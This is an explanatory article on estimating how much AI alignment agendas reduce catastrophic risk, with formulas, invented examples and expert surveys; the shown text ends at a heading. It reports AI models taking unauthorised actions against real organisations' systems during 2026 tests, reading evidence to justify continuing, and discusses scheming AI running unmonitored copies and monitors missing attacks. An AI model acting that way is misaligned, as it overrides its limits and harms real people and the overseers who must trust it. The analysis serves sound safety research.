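# Estimating how much an AI alignment research agenda reduces catastrophic risk

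## What the estimate is and how its factors multiply

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, or on limiting the harm if they do not. An alignment agenda is a programme of such work with a shared approach. Some researchers and funders try to estimate how much an agenda lowers the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Nobody can measure this reduction, so they multiply the probability of the catastrophe, the probability that the research produces a working result in time, the probability that the companies building the most advanced AI would use that result, and the fraction of the danger it would then remove. The product is the agenda's expected risk reduction. Estimators can calculate it for a whole agenda or for additional work on it, such as one more team, and the two answers can be very different.

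The catastrophe in these estimates is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a loss so deep that humanity never recovers. A single piece of research changes the probability of such a catastrophe very little, so some estimates use a small unit called the microdoom. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute probability of existential catastrophe, so one percentage point equals 10,000 microdooms.

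### Agendas, threats and the wish for one number

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third annual survey of the field, describes an agenda called *Pragmatic interpretability*, in which researchers use lightweight tools to study the inner workings of trained models. Probes read off what a model's internal activity represents, and steering alters that activity to change the model's behaviour. The agenda's theory of change, or account of how the work should reduce harm, is that such tools could soon help developers detect, for example, a model with hidden goals.

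An agenda's effect on risk has to be estimated separately for each threat model, which is a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) describes two very different ones. In one, people with access to a data centre full of expert-level AI biochemists invent a virus far worse than smallpox. In the other, humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. A probe for hidden goals could help a good deal in preventing the loss of control, but it would do little to prevent the virus, since an AI that helps a murderer may have no hidden goals.

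People who have to choose between projects want a single figure. *Cost-Effectiveness* explains how Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, compares its grants, using the example of a cheap scanner for lead in paint. Regulatory bodies must validate the scanner's accuracy, national regulators must use it where lead paint is a serious health risk, and its use must reduce the lead in paint on the market. The funder puts a probability on each step and multiplies its best guesses, which gives an expected reduction of 0.16% in the global lead burden. For $350,000, that comes to about 23,000 years of healthy life, more than three times the funder's minimum return. These steps closely match those in an alignment estimate, where a tool must work, people must use it, and harm must fall as a result.

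The evidence is less similar, because doctors can go back and measure lead in children's blood, but nobody can run history both with and without an alignment agenda. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026, written some years earlier), NunoSempere therefore rules out randomised trials of work on existential risk. A funder still needs a maximum price. NunoSempere derives one by supposing that the community concerned with existential risk spends all its money and brings the risk to zero. It would then have paid about $5.4 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed (range $1.49 million to $13.2 million), and a funder should be eager to accept an offer at that price. To use this threshold, a funder must be able to estimate how much a project reduces the risk.

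Jones, an economist at Stanford, needs a similar quantity for a whole economy. In his model, the ratio of what society should spend on reducing the risk to what it should consume is the product of three factors: how strongly the risk responds to spending, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives relative to a year's consumption. With deliberately low values, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Jones can draw on surveys and government practice for the risk and the value of life, but for the response to spending he offers a figure that he finds plausible. An estimate for a research agenda is meant to fill this gap, one agenda at a time.

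### The framework behind the method

The method comes from the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which is used to compare whole problems, such as malaria and climate change. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how far extra effort would advance the solution, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives.

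In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, arrived at nearly the same three factors from another direction, in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He asked what an extra dollar of research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is. If people have already invested z dollars, he took the extra dollar's chance of producing a solution this year to be k/z, where k is a constant for the problem. If having the solution this year instead of next is worth B, the dollar is worth

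k × B / z

B is importance, 1/z is neglectedness and k is tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, and he counted the agreement as some evidence that it is sound.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours turned the idea into a scoring system. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, solvability, its word for tractability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of direct effort would solve. 80,000 Hours had brought in that definition in February 2017 to replace a qualitative score. The gain from precise definitions is that the units cancel:

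(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

In an invented example, solving a problem would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. A thousand people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it. One more person is a thousandth of a doubling, so that person contributes 10% × 1% × 1/1,000, or one microdoom. In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, where two points represent a factor of ten, the problem scores 16 for scale, 4 for solvability and 6 for neglectedness. The organisation puts little weight on the absolute figures and uses the scores to rank problems. Even then, it is reasonably confident in a ranking only if two problems are four points apart, a hundredfold difference.

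For existential risks the "good done" is itself a probability, and the expression gets shorter. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, where he compares work aimed at early and at late arrival of advanced AI, writes the value of a marginal unit of work on a problem X as

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

where p(X) is the probability that humanity will face X and m(X) is the probability that the extra unit of work solves it. A project abstract from the Future of Life Institute proposed a fuller model of what extra resources in AI safety achieve at the margin, and it names the estimation of parameters as a major part of the job.

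For a single agenda, m(X) covers everything between an extra year of someone's research and an averted catastrophe, including decisions by companies that the researcher may never meet. The informal guide *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) points out that an approach may only ever address part of a problem. It argues, for example, that no amount of investment in technical alignment could nearly eliminate the risk that rogue AI agents make the Earth uninhabitable. In *Factoring cost effectiveness*, Cotton-Barratt had already separated the value of an area from the value of a project within it, multiplying the area's cost-effectiveness by a "leverage ratio" for the project. Estimates for alignment agendas go further and split m(X) into the steps that research has to pass through.

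### The formula

For each threat, the estimate multiplies four quantities. It then adds up the threats and subtracts whatever risk the research itself creates:

**Expected risk reduction = Σ over threats (baseline risk × change in success probability × adoption probability × effectiveness) − backfire term**

The product follows from the ordinary rule for the probability of a chain of events. An agenda averts a catastrophe only if the catastrophe was otherwise on its way, the research succeeds in time, developers adopt the result, and the result is enough to stop that particular catastrophe. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of its first link, times the probability of each later link given all the earlier ones. If B is the baseline risk, s the success probability, a the adoption probability and e the effectiveness, the risk that remains is

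B × (1 − s × a × e)

Extra work that raises s lowers the remaining risk by B × a × e times the increase in s, which is the term inside the sum. Each factor measures a different quantity and is conditional on different things.

| Factor | Question | What the estimator takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | How likely is a catastrophe from this threat? | The agenda yields no usable result; other safety work goes on as expected |
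| Change in success probability | How much likelier does the work make a working result in time? | The world is one in which the threat would otherwise cause a catastrophe |
| Adoption probability | Will the developers who matter use the result? | The threat, and a working result that exists in time |
| Effectiveness | What fraction of the baseline risk does the result remove? | The threat, the result and its adoption |

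The backfire term is separate from the product because research can do damage whether or not it succeeds, for example by speeding up AI development. Like everything else in the estimate, it is measured as an absolute probability of catastrophe. If it is larger than the sum, the agenda increases the risk.

The formula assumes that the extra work changes only the chance of success, with adoption and effectiveness fixed. But some work changes other factors. For example, a team that writes good software for a known technique may hardly affect whether the technique works but make companies much more likely to use it. In that case, the estimate is the difference between s × a × e with and without the work, multiplied by the baseline.

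The baseline needs more care than its plain name suggests. It is the risk if the agenda produces nothing usable, whereas a published forecast of AI catastrophe normally allows for all the safety work that the forecaster expects, this agenda included. Jones keeps the two apart in his model of spending. He writes the risk δ at a level of spending x per person as

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx)

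Here e is the base of natural logarithms, δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove (his central value is one half), α governs how effective the spending is, and N is the number of people who pay. When x is zero, the formula returns δ₀. As spending grows without limit, the risk falls toward (1 − φ) × δ₀. His φ corresponds to effectiveness, but for all mitigation together. An estimate for one agenda uses a different baseline, in which that agenda's result is missing but everyone else's work remains.

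Mistakenly using a forecast as the baseline understates an agenda's benefit, and the error is larger for more promising agendas. Suppose the true baseline is 10% and an agenda has an 80% chance of success (s), a 90% chance of adoption (a) and 90% effectiveness (e). The agenda removes an expected 64.8% of the risk, so a forecaster who knows all this will forecast about 3.5%. That figure already accounts for the agenda's benefit, so multiplying it by the agenda's factors gives roughly a third of the right answer. Dividing the forecast by 1 − s × a × e corrects the error by turning 3.5% back into 10%, though the correction is tiny for a weak agenda.

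### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented. An agenda addresses one threat, with a baseline risk of 10%. Without a certain team, the agenda has a 20% chance of producing a working result in time, and with the team it has 22%. If the result exists, there is a 50% chance that the developers who matter will use it, and in that case it removes 30% of the risk. The team's contribution is

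10% × (22% − 20%) × 50% × 30% = 0.03%

that is, 0.03 percentage points, or 300 microdooms. At NunoSempere's threshold of $5.4 million per hundredth of a point, a funder should be eager to pay up to about $16 million for it. At the ends of his range the sum is $4.5 million or $40 million.

The whole programme, with the team in it, comes out at

10% × 22% × 50% × 30% = 0.33%

or 3,300 microdooms. Of these, 3,000 were there before the team arrived. Both figures are correct, and they suit different decisions. Someone who wonders whether the agenda deserves to exist wants 3,300. Someone with the team's grant application on the desk wants 300, and an application that claimed the full 3,300 would overstate the team's contribution eleven times.

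Risk reductions from other threats are added to the total, and any risk the work creates is subtracted. If the same result would also remove 5% of the risk from a second threat with a baseline of 4%, the team reduces risk by a further 4% × 2% × 50% × 5%, or 20 microdooms, for a total of 320. If its publications also speed up AI development enough to add 50 microdooms of risk, the net reduction is 270.

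Adoption shows how the factors interact. If the team also raises the adoption probability from 50% to 51%, its contribution to the main threat rises from 300 to 366 microdooms. The extra percentage point adds 66 microdooms because it applies to the agenda's whole 22% chance of success, including the 20 points that the team isn't responsible for.

NunoSempere prefers to guess the total effect of the AI safety community and divide by its size, rather than build the estimate from the bottom up in this way. The bottom-up method multiplies one researcher's chance of working on a sound agenda by the chance that the agenda then averts a catastrophe that nothing else would have averted, and the product is too small to judge intuitively. But his method gives an average over everyone in the field, so it cannot be used to compare agendas.

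### Absolute and relative reduction

The 300 microdooms are an absolute reduction in the probability of catastrophe. The relative reduction is the fraction of the baseline that the research removes. In the example it is 2% × 50% × 30%, or 0.3%, and it doesn't depend on the baseline. Two people who agree about the research will therefore agree on the 0.3%, but they may still disagree widely about the absolute reduction, which is 30 microdooms if the baseline is 1% and 1,500 if it is 50%.

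In ordinary language, "This work cuts AI risk by 10%" can mean an absolute fall from 20% to 10%, which is 100,000 microdooms, or a relative fall from 20% to 18%, which is 20,000. A relative figure also needs to state which risk it is a fraction of. If the threat in the example accounts for half of a total AI risk of 20%, the same team removes 0.3% of the risk from that threat and 0.15% of the total.

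Relative reductions are enough to compare two teams working against the same threat. The same baseline risk multiplies both estimates and cancels, so people can compare the teams without agreeing on how likely the catastrophe is. Comparing agendas that address different threats, or AI safety with pandemic prevention, requires absolute reductions because the baselines don't cancel.

### Counting the same thing twice

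A product of probabilities can be wrong even when each number looks reasonable, most often because one factor already includes another. Suppose an expert estimating the chance of success takes "success" to mean a technique that companies run on their models. Her figures for the invented agenda would be 10% without the team and 11% with it, because they already account for adoption. Multiplying by the 50% for adoption again would halve the team's contribution to 150 microdooms. Effectiveness is also counted twice if "success" means a solution to the whole problem. Writing down what counts as a working result before anyone estimates its probability avoids this, as long as a person could check the result without knowing what companies do next.

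Threats can also overlap. A list with separate lines for "AI with hidden goals" and "AI seizes power" counts many of the same catastrophes twice, since an AI that seizes power may well have hidden its goals first. If both lines have a baseline of 10% and mostly describe the same events, adding the two results credits the team with close to 600 microdooms for averting one set of disasters. The categories must be mutually exclusive, and their baselines cannot add up to more than the total probability of catastrophe.

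Agendas also overlap, which causes an error only when someone adds up their separate estimates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques by seven failure modes, the conditions in which a technique may well fail to provide safety. They do this to study defence in depth, which combines several imperfect protections and works only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. Suppose two invented agendas both succeed, developers adopt them, and each would remove 60% of a 10% risk if used alone. Adding the estimates gives an impossible 120% reduction. If the agendas fail independently, 40% of 40% of the risk remains, so together they remove 84% of it, and the second agenda adds 2.4 percentage points to the reduction from the first. If they fail in exactly the same cases, together they remove 60% and the second adds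 nothing, although its effectiveness when used alone is the same. Anyone who wants a total therefore has to recompute the baseline after each agenda, with the earlier ones in place.

The older framework can also mislead when the boundaries of the problem are loose. 80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, since what matters is the ratio between them. Suppose an agenda has 20 researchers, while perhaps 1,000 people work in some way on the whole risk from misaligned AI (both numbers are invented). An estimator who combines the neglectedness of the agenda with the scale of the whole risk gets a result 50 times too high. The *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* guide describes a way to exploit loose boundaries, which it calls the cause-stuffing pump. An estimator might start with a project to vaccinate 100 people, then redefine the problem to include 100,000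 more who live in a war zone and whom nobody can reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold. Tractability seldom differs between problems by more than a hundredfold, according to a popular rule of thumb, so the estimator lowers it by at most that much. The project now seems ten times better than before, though the money would still go to the same 100 people. In an alignment estimate, a separate effectiveness factor partly guards against this, because the estimator must state how much of the enlarged threat the research could affect.

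### Conditional and unconditional probabilities

Every factor after the baseline is conditional on the ones before it, so using an unconditional number for one of them distorts the estimate even if the number is accurate. In the invented example, adoption is 50% given that the result exists. But a well-informed person asked "how likely is it that developers will use this agenda's result?" would say 11%, because the chance of there being a result is only 22%. Using 11% instead of 50% again counts the chance of success twice, and it reduces the team's estimate from 300 microdooms to 66.

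The opposite mistake is possible with the baseline. Cotton-Barratt states in an appendix that his p(X) is an absolute probability, not one conditional on humanity reaching the point where it might face the problem. Forecasts of AI risk are often conditional, for instance on AI that can outdo humans at most work arriving this century. If the 10% in the example were conditional in this way, and the chance of such AI arriving were 60%, the baseline would be 6% and the estimate for the team would be 180 microdooms.

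The success probability must be estimated for the worlds where things would otherwise go wrong. This condition is the hardest to respect, because research may be hardest in those worlds. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the easy one, AI systems are fairly manageable, the baseline risk is 2%, and the team adds 3.6 points to the chance of success. In the hard one, the risk is 18% and the team adds only 0.4 points. The formula should be applied to each situation separately and the results then averaged. The two situations contribute equally, and the team is worth 108 microdooms, about a third of the 300 obtained earlier from the average risk of 10% and the average rise of 2 points. The rise in success probability that belongs in the formula is 0.72 points rather than 2, because nine tenths of the catastrophes in this example happen in the hard situation, where the team hardly helps.

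## How much of the total risk an agenda addresses

The formula uses the baseline risk from a single threat, whereas most published forecasts cover AI catastrophe as a whole. Multiplying the total risk by the threat share, which is the fraction of that risk that comes from a given threat, gives the baseline risk for that threat. For example, if the total risk is 10% and loss of control has a share of 60%, the baseline risk from loss of control is 6%. An agenda that addresses only threats with small shares cannot reduce the total risk by much, however well the research goes.

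### Weighting an agenda step by step

The estimator lists the threats, gives each a probability, and notes which ones the agenda addresses and to what extent. In an invented example, the total risk is 10%, made up of 6% from loss of control, 3% from terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon, and 1% from a small group using AI to seize power. These threats account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total risk.

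The agenda is a detector for hidden goals in AI models. Suppose that 4 of the 6 points for loss of control come from AI that conceals its goals, and 2 from AI that pursues an assigned task recklessly. If the detector works and developers adopt it, it removes 60% of the risk from hidden goals and none of the risk from recklessness. That is 2.4 points out of 6, or 40% of the threat. It also removes 20% of the risk from a power grab, because it sometimes exposes a secret loyalty that the group has trained into a model. Against the terrorists it does nothing. Weighted by share, the detector would remove

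60% × 40% + 30% × 0% + 10% × 20% = 26%

of the total risk, which is 2.6 percentage points or 26,000 microdooms. This is the most the agenda could achieve, before any allowance for the chance that the research fails or that developers ignore it. A supporter could truthfully claim that the agenda addresses threats with a combined share of 70%, but that figure is nearly three times too high for an estimate. The percentages for "how far" are the effectiveness factor under another name, so nobody should multiply by effectiveness again later.

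### Carlsmith's product for one threat

The best-known estimate of the risk from a single threat model is Carlsmith's (2021) Open Philanthropy report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. His argument has six premises, each about what will happen by 2070.

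| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
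| The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He treated these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. Others have since explored that range with probability distributions. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because AI could seek power and cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

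Carlsmith's 5% is an absolute probability for one threat. To turn it into a threat share, an estimator has to divide it by a total risk that includes the threats he left out, such as AI that gives the wrong people power. The 5% is also a forecast rather than a baseline, because he allowed for decades of progress in safety research when he chose 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems.

The breakdown helps show which premises an agenda affects. Better alignment techniques would mainly lower the 40% for difficulty, while better monitoring of deployed systems might keep a failure from growing into permanent disempowerment. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, cutting any one of them by a given proportion cuts the total risk by the same proportion. For example, lowering the 40% for difficulty to 36% reduces the total by a tenth, or about 5,000 microdooms.

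The table also makes the estimate easy to update. AI agents now work for many hours on their own, and someone who takes it as settled that such systems can be built and that there are incentives to build them only has to multiply the remaining probabilities: 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%.

### What surveys say about the shares

Carlsmith covered one threat in depth, while *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) covered several. In August 2020, the researchers wrote to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to have been responsible, supposing that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, so their answers are already threat shares.

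Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI: a single hostile system that quickly takes over the world, many systems that have learned to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The other two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse. Each of the five had a median between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had the highest, at 20%. The medians add up to well under 100%, so an estimator has to rescale them to use them as weights. A list of threats also needs a row for scenarios nobody has thought of yet, and these respondents would have given that row a large share of the risk.

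The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The middle half of the answers for the single hostile system ranged from 5% to 20%, which would make a fourfold difference to the estimated value of an agenda aimed at that scenario. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

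A reader of the survey matched its scenarios to fields of research and calculated that work on cooperation was half as important as work on hard alignment problems. Clarke replied that the respondents were too uncertain for this, that the scenarios overlapped, and that fields don't correspond one-to-one with scenarios. For instance, better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Clarke thought it more useful to compare specific plans, which supports weighting agendas rather than whole fields.

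Another survey, from May 2021, is relevant to how much of the risk technical research could remove. It was sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. They estimated the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. They also estimated the probability that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median for that question was 30% and the mean about 40%.

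"Enough" research meant an effort on the scale of ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before human-level AI arrived. Even so, one respondent answered 20% to the research question and 90% to the other, because they thought research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave the research question the higher number, because AI poses dangers other than misalignment that also have technical solutions. The ratio of the medians, two thirds, is a rough ceiling on the share of the risk that all technical research combined could address, and any single agenda will address much less.

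Both surveys are out of date, since they came before ChatGPT. Newer studies have more respondents but ask different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if organisations and governments add no new safeguards and then if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

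| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic efforts | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, approximates the effectiveness of all safeguards together. The approximation is loose because each expert could imagine a different set of safeguards, and most would include laws as well as research.

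The bigger obstacle is that catastrophe was defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A threat that often causes $100 billion of damage may rarely end civilisation, so these weights could be badly wrong for existential risk.

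Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models about the risk of extinction and similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 10%. Loss of control was the most likely primary cause in 88% of answers, a competitive race in 10%, and malicious use in almost none. These percentages show how often each cause was ranked first, not how much of the risk it accounts for. If every model attributed 51% of the risk to loss of control and 49% to malicious use, all of the answers would still name loss of control. Kauk also warns that the answers probably reflect training data, including published expert polls.

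For comparison, he cites 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023. Their median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Anyone who needs an absolute figure has to multiply the agenda's share of the risk, which is uncertain, by a total that is at least as uncertain.

### Where to draw the lines between threats

A list of threats should make it easy to see which ones an agenda can affect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) presents a list that Google DeepMind designed for this purpose, with risks grouped by the kind of countermeasure they need. In misuse, a person instructs the AI to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend. In mistakes, the AI causes harm without realising it. Structural risks arise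 from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

DeepMind's technical plan divides risk into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and covers only the first two. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and they think structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily supply. They give no probabilities, so the plan doesn't show how much of the total risk falls in each area. They also state that the areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help steal its own model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse.

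Broad risk categories such as misuse can hide large differences in what an agenda affects. Misuse includes both terrorists gaining a dangerous capability and leaders using AI to make their power permanent. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps against terrorists, but it helps much less against a chief executive or government with authority over the model.

Misalignment risk can be divided in a similar way. AI control is an agenda that aims to prevent harm even from models that are working against their developers. Some of its researchers focus on scheming by the earliest AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous, at companies that make a reasonable effort to prevent catastrophe. They argue that most of this risk comes from AI that the company uses internally to develop more AI. These systems need access to computing power and model weights, which they could abuse to run unmonitored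 copies of themselves, and restricting that access is expensive.

If they are right, an agenda that secures only internal use could still address most of the risk from early scheming, though not most of AI risk. For example, if early scheming made up 20% of total AI risk and internal use accounted for 70% of that share (both numbers are invented), the agenda would address 14% of the total.

An entry in the table can also be negative. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, since an AI that reliably follows human intentions will also follow bad ones. They think this trade-off is avoidable in principle. An estimator can count this harm in the misuse row or in the backfire term, but not in both.

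### Catastrophes with more than one cause

With no new safeguards, the probabilities of catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues collected add up to more than 200%, which shows how much the risk categories overlap. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other six had more than 5%. Some of this overlap is double counting, because AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Better definitions can fix that, but not the overlap that occurs when a catastrophe needs several things to go wrong together.

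*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a careful way of splitting up the outcomes. Some existential outcomes follow a sudden catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and others, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power, do not. If C is the sudden catastrophe, E an existential outcome, and Q the chance of avoiding every such outcome once C has happened, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

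These two branches cannot overlap, so their risks can be added together. Their causes can overlap, however, because misalignment, misuse, careless organisations and competition may each contribute to either branch. Competition may cause harm by weakening the safeguards against the other three.

Suppose the total risk is 10%, again with invented numbers. Of those 10 percentage points, 4 come from disasters that require both an AI with hidden goals and a race that makes its developer skip the checks, 3 from hidden goals alone, 2 from disasters that require both the race and a malicious user, and 1 from another cause. Eliminating hidden goals would avert 7 points, ending the race 6, and stopping malicious users 2. Together with the 1 point from another cause, these are 70%, 60%, 20% and 10% of the total risk, which add up to 160%.

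Each of these numbers is the correct share for an agenda considered by itself, because removing any necessary cause prevents the catastrophe. Adding them would count some of the risk twice. Eliminating hidden goals and ending the race would together avert 90% of the risk, not 130%.

A threat's share of the total risk can also overstate the benefit of an agenda that addresses it, because a different threat may cause a catastrophe later. Suppose misuse has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in the 2030s and, if humanity survives, loss of control has a 20% chance of causing one in the 2040s. The total risk is 36%, of which misuse accounts for 20 points. Eliminating misuse lowers the total by only 16 points, to 20%, because loss of control would still cause a catastrophe in some of the cases where misuse no longer did. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, 69% of respondents had lowered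 their probability for the single hostile system since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some of them may have come to expect a different catastrophe first.

### When the agenda with the smaller share wins

If a problem accounts for a large share of the total risk, eliminating it would reduce that risk a lot. But the value of adding another team depends on how much closer that team brings us to eliminating the problem. The table below continues the invented example of the detector for hidden goals and adds a second agenda, safeguards that stop AI models from helping anyone make biological weapons.

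| | Baseline risk | Detector removes | Safeguards remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6% | 40% | 0% |
| Terrorist biological weapon | 3% | 0% | 50% |
| Power grab by a small group | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| **Risk removed if it works and developers use it** | | **2.6 points** | **1.5 points** |
| Rise in success probability from one more team | | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| Adoption probability | | 50% | 50% |
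| **Value of the team** | | **65 microdooms** | **150 microdooms** |

The detector addresses threats that make up 70% of the total risk, and the safeguards address a threat that makes up 30%. The extra team is still worth more than twice as much on the safeguards, because it raises their chance of success four times as much. This may be because the problem is easier or fewer people are working on it. The detector would be the better choice only if the team raised its chance of success by more than about 1.15 percentage points. Revising the estimated size of each threat would change the choice only if the revision were large. With everything else fixed, the baseline for loss of control would have to rise from 6% to more than 14%.

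### How the 2026 incidents should move the weights

Threat shares should change with new evidence, and some unusually direct evidence emerged in 2026. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

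In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. It now attributes the attacks to two forms of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to complete the task. It found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

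The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) discloses that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its tests. According to the technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, this happened 19 times across 122 attempts, with no known harm. Harm could come from agents exceeding their authority as well as from people misusing them, so the institute spoke of "a shift in the risk landscape", as reported in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

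DeepMind's definitions would class the attacks as mistakes if the models sincerely took the targets for simulations, and as misalignment if they recognised that the targets were real. AISI's technical paper left it uncertain how far Claude Mythos 5, whose conduct was the most serious, recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic tested this for one of its own four incidents, which involved the same model. When Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This makes it less plausible that the model was simply mistaken.

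To update the weights, an estimator asks how strongly each threat predicted what happened. In the invented example, loss of control consisted of 4 points from hidden goals and 2 from recklessness. Suppose that incidents like these had a 60% chance of occurring by now if the world was heading for a catastrophe from recklessness, and a 30% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a catastrophe from recklessness becomes

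(2% × 60%) ÷ (2% × 60% + 98% × 30%) = 3.9%

which is nearly double. Hidden goals slip from 4% to 3.9%, the other threats hardly move, and the total rises from 10% to 11.8%. The detector for hidden goals could still remove about 2.5 points, but this is now 22% of the total instead of 26%. Alarming news about misaligned AI has done nothing for an agenda aimed at a different kind of misalignment. An agenda that trains models to respect the limits of a task, on the other hand, now addresses a threat almost twice as large.

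The incidents are far from independent, because the same outside partner built all four of Anthropic's tests and Mythos 5 was responsible for the worst case at both organisations. Applying the two-to-one ratio separately to each of Anthropic's four incidents and to AISI's would multiply the odds by 32, which is too large an update. The models were also working on hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In Anthropic's simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If that decline continues, the share for recklessness should come down again.

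The incidents also give evidence about how much particular agendas would help. A detector for hidden goals might have found nothing, as the models seem to have had no goal except to finish the exercise. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. A different set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them, like the model, to treat the targets as simulated.

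## Estimating the chance of success when the difficulty is unknown

The next factor to estimate is the probability that the research succeeds, because even an agenda that addresses most of the risk achieves nothing if the research fails. For routine work, people can base estimates on similar jobs. For example, someone who has timed the proofreading of a few pages can predict fairly well how long a whole book will take. But nobody has built a reliable detector for hidden goals in a superintelligent AI, and experts may not know whether it would take a hundred researcher-years or a million.

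In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt offers a way to estimate the chance of solving one-off problems like this. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in effort, and that researchers solve it all at once when their total effort reaches D. This leaves out luck and differences between researchers, but he thinks including them would not change the results much. The chance of success after x units of effort is then the probability that D is at most x.

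### From ignorance to a formula

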